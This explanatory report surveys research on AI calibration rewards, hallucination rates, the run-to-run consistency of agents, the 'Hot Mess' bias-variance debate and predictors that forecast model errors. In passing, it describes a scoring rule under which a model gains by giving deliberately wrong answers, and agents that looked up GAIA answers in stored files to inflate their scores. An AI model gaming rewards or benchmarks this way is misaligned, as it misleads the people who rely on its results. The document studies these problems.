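A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19, and a wrong one loses 0.01.

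If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating *p* as its confidence. That reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some other ways of rewarding calibration would encourage deliberate mistakes. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A model could do better by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence, which would earn 0.

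Under Damani and colleagues' reward, answering never has a negative expected value, so training doesn't encourage the model to abstain. Instead, the model attaches a numerical confidence to each guess, which lets a deployer discard answers below a chosen threshold and a user decide which ones to check.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information to be sure of an answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering general knowledge, science and mathematics.

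| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward seems to have been almost completely confident in every answer. It was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is the error it would have if it always claimed 100% confidence. The same holds on the other tests, where it was right 53.9% of the time and had an error of 0.46. Its AUROC was 0.50 on both sets of tests, no better than chance.

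Compared with the ordinary reward, the calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 percentage points and nearly eliminated the calibration error. It slightly raised accuracy on the other tests. On HotpotQA, the model's stated confidence was right on average, but many wrong answers still had higher confidence than right ones, so its AUROC was only moderate, at 0.69.

Training on mathematics problems gave a similar result. Adding the calibration reward cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy, which went from 72.9% to 72.7%. In one variant, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This variant had the lowest calibration error but was right only 43.8% of the time on tests outside mathematics, compared with 52.5% for the model with the ordinary reward. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the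 model forget some of what it had learned. The model trained with the calibration reward but without fine-tuning was right 50.9% of the time on those tests, so most of the loss probably came from the fine-tuning.

Analysing uncertainty also took more computation. On HotpotQA, responses that included the analysis averaged 249 tokens (the fragments of text a model produces), compared with 92 for the ordinary model. When told to skip the analysis, the trained model used only 113 tokens. Its calibration error rose to 0.09, still far below the ordinary model's 0.37, so most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the extra writing.

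These results are strong evidence that accuracy and calibration need not conflict in a small model that gives short, checkable answers. They are weaker evidence about large models and long responses. The calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted one another.

*DiCal* (2026) adjusts a model's confidence after training without changing its parameters, so the model can't forget what it knows. It warns that people may trust a well-calibrated model too much, since answers given with 90% confidence are still wrong one time in ten. *I-CALM* (2026) examines incentives for a model to abstain when its confidence is low.

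### Does less guessing cost capability?

The net score on AA-Omniscience follows the penalty rule with a threshold of 50%, since a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns. The test's hallucination rate measures more directly how often models guess. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. In figures Artificial Analysis published in October and November 2026, the rate varies greatly among leading models. The table compares it with the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge.

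| Model | Hallucination rate | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 50 |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2, both overall and in accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Both models guess fairly often. But Gemini 4 Carbon guesses far less than Claude Opus 5.5 and is about as capable overall. Gemini 4 Argon is well behind, but it differs from the others in too many ways to attribute the gap to infrequent guessing.

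The index gives a small bonus for not guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the weight and avoiding hallucination 5%. If the hallucination component is 100 minus the hallucination rate, Carbon gains about two points over Opus from it (5% of the 39-point difference). Without that bonus, Carbon would be about one point behind Opus instead of one ahead. That gap is still small, so Carbon's caution doesn't appear to have lowered its score much.

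OpenAI's models support the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. It added that some other models had lowered their rates but lost accuracy. A newer model usually knows more, however, so its accuracy could hold steady even if it loses some right answers by abstaining. A cleaner test would train the same model with and without a penalty for guessing, as Damani and colleagues did with their calibration reward.

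The hallucination rate needs careful reading because it can depend on how long a model works on each question and can rise when a model improves. Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort, compared with the 11% reported at high effort. With Claude Fable 5.2, about 12 of every 21 responses that aren't correct are wrong, a rate of 57%. If the model learned the answers to five of the other nine questions and made no new errors, its rate would rise to 12/16, or 75%.

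A model with less knowledge can still be more useful in a larger system if it abstains reliably. Jackson and colleagues suggest using such models with external tools, because an abstention can serve as a signal to look something up. When a model gives a confident wrong answer instead, the system has no such signal.

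## Do stronger models behave the same way each time?

A model that doesn't know an answer may guess differently each time someone asks. An agent's results can vary widely too, because a different choice at an early step can change everything that follows. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office work in real business software. On one expense reimbursement task, Alibaba's Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while Google's Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. ByteDance's Doubao was the most predictable of the three but also the least useful, scoring 0.10 all three times.

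Averaging over many tasks hides most, but not all, of this variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by three models at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run the researchers picked. A new model that beats an old one by two or three points may therefore just have been lucky.

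Some of this spread remained at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word. Computers round numbers slightly as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result, and that order can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. A tiny difference in rounding can change which word is most probable, and everything the model writes next builds on that word.

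### Measuring consistency in agents

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, such as changing a flight. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

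Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model supported it. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and simulated faults such as timeouts. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100.

To measure whether an agent gets the same result each time, they take the share *p* of its runs on a task that succeeded and calculate:

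outcome consistency = the average, over all tasks, of (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1 on that task. Four successes (*p* = 0.8) give a score of 0.6² = 0.36, and three (*p* = 0.6) give 0.2² = 0.04. An agent with one task of each kind would succeed in 80% of its runs but have an outcome consistency of 0.47.

The formula comes from the variance of a pass/fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1. With only five runs, an agent that had a 50% chance of passing each one would still score about 0.2 on average.

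Figures from the first preprint aren't comparable with the current ones. A mistake in the original formula gave a score of 0 to every task on which the five runs disagreed, so four successes out of five scored the same as three.

### Rules and calibration improved most

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. The scores behind this conclusion are on the study's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table shows six of the 15 agents.

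| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | AUROC | Tasks with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 99% |
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 94% |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 98% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 91% |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 84% |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 67% |

Agents have clearly become better at following rules. The airline agents, for example, must check a customer's identity before opening an account. The least accurate agent broke a rule on a third of its tasks, while the best now do so on at most a few per cent. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violations. A language model, GPT-4o, judged whether an agent had broken a rule, so the figures include any mistakes it made.

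Calibration has improved too. The least accurate agent's confidence differed from its actual success rate by 64 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the best-calibrated agent.

Some of this improvement may not reflect better self-knowledge. An agent that always claims 90% confidence is off by 60 points if it is right 30% of the time, but by only 10 if it is right 80% of the time. Several of the tracker's scores would fit this pattern. If all the miscalibration is overconfidence, the least accurate agent claimed about 81% confidence on average (16.7% accuracy plus a 64-point error) and the most accurate claimed about 100% (80% plus 20 points). In that case, the agents were always confident, and the error shrank as their accuracy rose.

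Discrimination is a better test of whether an agent's confidence separates its failures from its successes, but progress on it has been poor. The most accurate agent has an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance, so checking only its least confident results would catch few more errors than checking at random. On τ-bench, newer models generally discriminate better, perhaps because the simulated customer's replies contain clues about whether the task succeeded. On GAIA, some of the newest models discriminate worse than older ones. Calibration and discrimination can improve together, as the agent with 74.6% accuracy has the best calibration and the best AUROC of all 15.

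### Has consistency improved?

The four most accurate agents score 0.81 to 0.87 on outcome consistency, and the other eleven score 0.55 to 0.80. This looks like more progress than Rabanser and colleagues' summary suggests. An agent that ran each task five times would score 0.85 if one run differed from the other four on about a quarter of the tasks and all five agreed on the rest.

Part of the increase in consistency follows from accuracy, though. An agent that is right 80% of the time can't score much below 0.36, even if chance decides whether it succeeds on each task, while one that is right half the time can score close to 0. But consistency can also differ between agents with similar accuracy. One agent is right on 50.3% of tasks and scores 0.55, while another is right on 52.8% and scores 0.73.

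The progress is also uneven. The newer models that Princeton added, released since January 2026, were all noticeably more accurate than earlier ones. Their reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall on GAIA than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier.

They also found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They explain this by saying that a larger model knows more ways to approach a task and so varies more from run to run. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that the tasks are far beyond the small models, which therefore fail consistently. An agent that is right 16.7% of the time can reach a consistency of 0.80 only by failing most tasks on every run. The measure also treats all failures as the same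 result, so five different wrong answers to one question count as perfectly consistent.

Agents can also reach the same result through different steps. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose the same types of action each time but vary their order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a somewhat different pattern in 1,140 runs by six models, where agents usually called the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to them. Variation in the details was harmless, but variation in the choice and order of tools was associated with failure. The study used only 19 tasks, and its findings may differ simply because those tasks left agents less freedom over the order. A deployer who wants to audit an agent's steps needs more consistency than one who cares only about the result.

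On GAIA, the amount of computation an agent used also varied considerably between runs of the same task, and for most models it varied more on harder tasks.

### Reworded instructions and simulated faults

Users rarely phrase a request the same way twice. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. Agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy. Most of the strongest models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, where an agent has only a few sensible ways to handle a request. Several lost much more on GAIA, possibly because a slight misreading can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

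Simulated faults did less damage, and eight of the 15 agents lost no measurable accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues find it odd that agents handle technical failures better than a change of wording. But the test of faults seems to have been mild. According to the published outline of the code, the testing software made 20% of tool calls fail at first, then retried them itself up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have ended in an error the agent had to handle.

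The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent set-up for each, and a different set-up could change the results. It ran agents at temperature zero, which may make them look more consistent than they are in use, since some work best at a higher temperature. However, the study's final version closed several loopholes that had let agents find GAIA's answers in a file stored with the task or on websites that host copies of the test. Looking up answers makes an agent seem more capable and more consistent than it is.

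### Random errors and repeated errors

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking again provides no warning. If its wrong answers vary, asking again can reveal that something is wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error comes from this kind of variation. They split the error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

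Bias is the error in the model's typical response, and variance is how much its responses scatter around that typical response. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. Hägele and colleagues divide variance by total error and call the result "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when all error is systematic, to 1, when all error comes from inconsistency.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 responses to each question.

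In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error when the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Questions that need long reasoning are usually harder, so the researchers also compared responses to the same question, splitting them at the median length. Variance made up a considerably larger share of the error in the longer responses, although accuracy was similar in both groups.

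This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may reason for longer because it hasn't settled on an answer, or because the question has several answers that a long argument can make plausible. When the researchers instead told models to reason for longer, variance's share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a warning sign of inconsistency, even though allowing more reasoning does no harm and can help.

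Model size had no consistent effect on the share of error that came from variance. In the Qwen3 family, that share fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so variance's share of error grew. The researchers interpret this to mean that models learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

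Hägele and colleagues collected 320 responses from o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and averaged the probabilities it gave to the answer options in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, as expected from statistical theory, while bias stayed the same. If a model has a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06, averaging six responses cuts the variance to 0.01 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.05, but further averaging cannot bring the error below 0.04.

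Averaging several attempts works well for questions, but less well for agents. Attempts at sending an email or deleting a file can't be averaged, because each one changes the situation for the next.

### Why a rising share need not mean more randomness

Suppose an old model has an error of 0.40, with 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance. A new model has an error of 0.10, with 0.04 from bias and 0.06 from variance. Variance's share of the error has risen from 25% to 60%, but variance itself has fallen by 40%. The new model is less random than the old one, and its systematic error has fallen even more.

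With pass/fail results, a higher success rate raises the share automatically. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let *p* be the chance of success on one test. The average result is *p*, which falls short of a perfect score by 1 − *p*, so:

bias² = (1 − *p*)²

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

The squared bias and the variance add up to the failure rate, 1 − *p*, and the variance's share of that total is *p*. Variance therefore accounts for 10% of the error on a test the model passes 10% of the time, and 90% on one it passes 90% of the time. Hägele and colleagues applied this kind of squared error to each check that a model's code had to pass in the software tasks.

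Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more extreme version of this problem in the main measure for multiple-choice questions. They ran the published code on invented sets of nine responses to a question with three options. When each response is a single letter, the formula treats the most common answer as almost all of the model's typical response. If that answer is right, the bias disappears and variance accounts for all the error, no matter how rarely the model answers wrongly.

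| How the nine responses fall | Variance's share of error |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 100% |
| Four right, three on one wrong option and two on the other | 99.7% |
| Three on each option | 94% |
| One right, eight on the same wrong option | 12.5% |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets a higher incoherence score than one that spreads its answers evenly over all three options.

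Over a whole test, variance's share of a model's error is roughly the number of responses that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. For example, suppose two models answer ten questions ten times each. The weak model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions and gets each of the other five wrong once, so 5 of its 55 wrong answers, or 9%, differ from its usual answer. The strong model's usual answer is right on all ten questions, and it gives three wrong answers in total. It departs from its usual answer less often than the weak model, but variance's share of its error is 100% because all three of its wrong answers are departures.

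Graham and colleagues also measured consistency in other ways, using the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions for three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They calculated how widely each model's answers were spread, how often two of its answers to the same question differed, how often an answer differed from the model's usual one, and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. All four measures were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest, so the larger models were more consistent on these questions, even where variance made up more of their error.

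This seems to conflict with Rabanser and colleagues' finding about smaller models, but the two studies count failure differently. A small model that is unsure between four options will pick different letters, which counts as inconsistent. A pass/fail measure counts the same model as consistent if it keeps failing an agent task, even if it fails in different ways.

The formula is a less likely explanation for the link between reasoning length and variance's share. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, and lower accuracy would tend to reduce the share. The long and short responses compared on the same question were also similarly accurate.

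### The dispute over "incoherence"

Soon after the paper appeared, RobertM made some of these points in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so. For the Gemma 3 models, the share of error due to variance fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. He also objects to the word "incoherence", because by the paper's definition a model that makes almost no errors can be highly incoherent, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent.

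RobertM's main concern is what Hägele and colleagues infer about AI safety. They suggest that advanced AI systems may fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. He replies that a very capable system could make few errors, with variance accounting for a large share of them, and still pursue harmful goals effectively.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, defended the approach. He expects measured trends in the parts of a model's error to predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. He also thinks a model whose errors are mostly variance would be much better than one whose errors are mostly bias, because its unwanted behaviour would be less consistent. But Hägele and colleagues did revise their blog post, where they now explain that they measure what errors look like, not how often they occur, and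 describe the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

The criticism of the size results is persuasive for someone deciding whether to rely on a model. They need to know how often the model's results will vary, and the share of error due to variance doesn't show this unless they also know the total error.

### Clear questions and open-ended work

Newer models are very consistent when a question has a clear answer. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that leave little room for different readings or for having no preference. One asks whether it is okay to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the wallet back. The researchers asked 16 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, each question 20 times. Another language model then grouped the answers so that each group contradicted the others.

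The researchers report the result as an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all 20 answers are compatible, 2 if they split evenly between two positions, and about 1.2 if one answer contradicts the other 19. The 16 models averaged 1.06. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. The researchers designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so these results don't show that the models are consistent in general.

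Further training can make a model less consistent. When Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to describe itself 20 times, all its answers agreed. A version further trained on examples of insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions. Across the full set of questions, that version averaged about 2.4 positions per question. Mixing ordinary examples into the extra training restored consistency in two other models, though the researchers tried this only a few times.

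Open-ended work produces much more variation. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments over and over and asked for the main themes, such as the top five reasons for giving feedback. They measured the difference between two runs as "theme churn":

theme churn = 1 − 2*M*/(*K*₁ + *K*₂)

Here *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of themes in the two runs, and *M* is the number that match. Opus 4.8 had an average churn of 0.765, which means that only about 1.2 themes would match if each run listed five. An agent that used the same model but worked from a fixed set of categories had a churn of 0.104. Bagal and colleagues matched themes by the similarity of their names, so some of the difference between runs may come from new labels for the same complaint. They also measured only stability, so a system that gave the same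 wrong answer every time would still have low churn.

Opus 4.8 was also one of the 16 models that rarely contradicted themselves on clear questions. The difference probably arises because there are many reasonable ways to group a thousand complaints, so the model can use a new one each time without making a mistake. But a manager who compares this month's list of complaints with last month's can't tell whether the customers have changed their minds or the model has regrouped their comments.

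## Can a statistical predictor foresee errors that users cannot?

Users judge a model by the few answers they have seen. An assessor, a program trained on a model's past results to predict its errors, can learn from thousands. Larger models have often been easier for assessors to predict than smaller ones, which is the strongest evidence against a simple trade-off between capability and predictability.

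Most of the evidence comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the study that introduced "ability profiles" for AI models. Its first author is again Lexin Zhou. The researchers posted it in March 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version on 1 April 2026.

### From ratings to a forecast

The researchers wrote 18 scales to rate what a question demands. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice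 question with four options.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people had agreed on.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. LLaMA 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

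The researchers illustrate the method with a model that has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model falls two levels short on the second ability, so it will probably fail. One of their formulas turns each gap into a chance of coping with that demand:

chance = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − demand))

| Ability | Demand | Difference | Chance of coping |
|---|---|---|---|
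| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

The formula then combines the chances, for instance by taking their geometric mean (here, the fourth root of their product). Ignoring guessing, this gives 0.52. If the second demand were 1 instead of 4, the result would be 0.82. The formula ranks the two questions sensibly, but 52% seems far too high when the model has only a 12% chance of meeting one of the question's demands. Across the 15 models in the study, this version had an average AUROC of 0.74, and its forecasts were off by about 21 percentage points.

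The study's main results come from a random forest, which doesn't use the ability profile. A random forest makes its forecast by combining the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts questions by a series of rules, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. The researchers trained a separate forest for each model on its past successes and failures, so the forest could learn which combinations of demands the model can't handle. Once the questions had ratings, training took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor.

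### Were larger models easier to forecast?

The table shows the AUROC of the forests' forecasts for six of the 15 models. For the last two columns, the researchers excluded whole tasks or benchmarks from the training data.

| Model | Accuracy | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 16% | 0.774 | 0.741 | 0.718 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 22% | 0.785 | 0.733 | 0.716 |
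| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 68% | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.826 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 75% | 0.841 | 0.812 | 0.703 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.853 | 0.811 | 0.710 |
| Weighted average of all 15 | | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |

On familiar tasks, GPT-4o's errors were much easier to forecast than those of davinci-002, an older OpenAI model without human-feedback training. In the LLaMA family, the AUROC rose with every increase in model size, on both familiar tasks and new benchmarks. The forecasts were well calibrated, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks.

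The reasoning models fit the trend less well. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for o1, the most accurate model in the study, fell by 0.143, compared with 0.056 for GPT-4o. This left it slightly below the AUROC for davinci-002, one of the least accurate models, so o1 was no easier to forecast. New benchmarks are probably the closest of the three tests to everyday use, where people ask things that no tester thought of.

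Other predictors did worse on new material. The researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA model to forecast success from the text of each question, using 300 GPU hours for each model being forecast. This predictor matched the random forest on familiar tasks but fell to 0.692 on new benchmarks. A predictor that used only an average of standard word embeddings fell to 0.480, slightly worse than chance. Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that forecasts get worse on unfamiliar questions, and that the pairs of model and assessor that did best on familiar questions were not the best on new ones.

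*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the study it contributed to, reports "~88% accuracy" in predicting the performance of GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 405B on new tasks. The figure appears to be the AUROC for familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the share of forecasts that are correct.

### Why AUROC depends on the questions

The AUROC can change even if the model and the predictor stay the same. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It solves one task nine times and the other only once. Suppose a predictor is given only these success rates.

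The ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the success is on the easy task and the failure is on the hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. It ranks one pair incorrectly. In the other 18, both attempts are at the same task and have the same forecast, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

Now suppose there are nine tasks like the easy one and one like the hard one. Half of the failures are now on easy tasks, up from a tenth, and the predictor can't distinguish these from successes on the same tasks. The AUROC falls to 0.74, although the agent is no less predictable on any individual task.

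The mix of easy and hard questions may also explain much of the pattern across the 15 models. The researchers say their questions include too few very hard ones for o1 and too few very easy ones for davinci-002. GPT-4o was between the two in ability, so the set included many questions it was almost sure to get right and many it was almost sure to get wrong. Adding harder questions might raise the AUROC for o1, and adding easier ones might raise it for davinci-002. The results therefore don't prove that scaling makes models more predictable, or that reasoning makes them less so.

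Comparing models with similar accuracy on the same questions reduces this problem. LLaMA 3.1 405B was right 68% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 was right 70% of the time. On new benchmarks, the ratings predicted LLaMA's errors with an AUROC of 0.818 and the reasoning model's with an AUROC of 0.691, which looks like a real difference. But the reasoning model is also far smaller, so either its size or its training could be responsible.

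Some of the forecasts' success may also come from the format of the tests. In the study's supplementary information, a forest given only three ratings (how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess) had an average AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks. Being able to guess improves a model's chances on a multiple-choice question, but few users give a chatbot four options to choose from. However, a forest without these three ratings scored 0.827, slightly below the full version, so the forecasts don't depend on them.

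### Refusing tasks before GPT-3 attempts them

*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that shows how a deployer might use such forecasts. The experiment involved data wrangling, which means putting spreadsheet entries into a standard format. A user gives the model a few examples, such as dates rewritten in the same style, and the model converts the rest.

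One random forest was trained on results from four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 Google models. It used simple features of the text, such as whether an entry contained digits or an @ sign, along with the language model's size and the number of examples in the prompt, but not the model's answer. Even so, its AUROC for the GPT-3 models was 0.916, close to the 0.929 for GPT-3's own confidence, which is available only after the model has run.

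When the researchers refused every case with a forecast success chance below 1%, they avoided 46% of failures and lost 1.5% of correct answers. For a model that is right 60% of the time, about the average for the GPT-3 models in the study, this would avoid 184 failures and lose nine correct answers in every thousand cases. About 5% of the refused cases would then have succeeded, compared with the forecast of less than 1%. Although the forest was less well calibrated than GPT-3's own confidence, the rule would still avoid about 20 failures for each correct answer lost.

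The forest's forecasts again scored slightly better for larger GPT-3 models. From the smallest model to the largest, the AUROC rose from 0.901 to 0.917 and the Brier score fell from 0.144 to 0.125. But the largest model was also right more often, 69% of the time compared with 52%, so always forecasting each model's average success rate would also have given it a lower Brier score, about 0.214 compared with 0.249. The forest improved on both baselines by about 42%, so by this measure the largest model's errors were no easier to predict.

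Data wrangling is also an unusually favourable case. The entries come in a limited number of formats, and a program can check the features instantly. In an earlier test, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 56% with one example to almost 90% with ten. A user could learn to foresee many of those failures without a statistical model.

### Newer models and agents

None of the 15 models in the *Nature* study is newer than early 2025. In a 2026 note on the method, the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version. The scales have no upper limit, but the current questions reach only a limited difficulty. The team proposes a second set of ratings, from 5 to 10 and above, for questions too hard for the present scale to tell apart. Without such questions, a predictor would have few failures of the strongest models to learn from.

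In separate work on agents, *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks to estimate how hard a task is before any agent attempts it. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses a coding agent's language model, the software around the model and features of the task to predict whether the agent will succeed. The task features include the reference solution, which a deployer would not have for new work.

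Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor of coding agents' success that had an AUROC of 0.841 on new tasks. A version that used only the problem description scored 0.786. These figures are similar to those for language models, so agents' success can still be forecast even though their work is longer and more varied.

But such forecasts are about tasks, and an agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used records of repeated attempts to separate predicting which tasks an agent will fail from predicting which attempts will fail. More than 99.93% of the pairs of attempts used to compute the usual AUROC differed in task or model. A predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task had an AUROC of up to 0.945, but it was no better than chance at telling a model's successful attempts at a task from its failed ones.

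Early in an attempt, programs that monitored the agent's actions did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55 when the model and task stayed the same. By the time they improved, the agent had already used much of the computation that stopping early might have saved. In simulations, stopping attempts early was worthwhile only at an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

Despite this limit, the forecasts still have some use for a deployer. A company deciding which repairs to give a coding agent needs to know which ones it usually fails. In the three largest sets of records, models had both succeeded and failed on only 22% to 28% of the tasks they attempted, though more attempts would probably have raised these shares. Forecasting by task can therefore identify many failures, but it can't predict whether a particular attempt will succeed on a task the agent solves half the time.

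### When a tool can foresee errors but users can't

People do much worse than these predictors. The supplementary information to the *Nature* study cites an online challenge by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance. It also cites work by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that a model's explanations don't help people judge reliably whether its answer is right. Longer explanations made people more confident whether or not the answer was correct.

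The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people and predictors forecast results on different questions. A random forest also learns from thousands of graded answers, while most users have a few conversations and little feedback. The researchers suggest that ability profiles could help people make better forecasts. The profiles may help users choose a model for a type of job, but few users will compare 18 abilities with 18 demands before asking a question.

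A model's errors can become harder for users to foresee while remaining fairly easy for a program to forecast. Many of the same researchers found that people can't identify a safe level of difficulty. That finding is compatible with the predictor's AUROC of 0.88, because human difficulty is only one possible guide to a model's errors. A random forest that combines 19 ratings can find patterns that difficulty alone doesn't reveal.

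Users benefit from these patterns only if someone uses the predictor, and publishing a good AUROC does not help them by itself. A deployer can run the predictor on each request and send risky requests to a person, so users don't need to foresee the errors themselves.

Each model in the *Nature* study had its own forest, so a deployer who switches to a new version has to test that version and train a new forest. The study offers a shorter set of 6,179 questions to reduce the amount of testing. Even an up-to-date predictor will miss some kinds of error. Two phrasings of a question usually get the same ratings, and therefore the same forecast, even if the model answers one correctly and the other wrongly. Forecasts are also least reliable on unfamiliar requests, where users may need them most.

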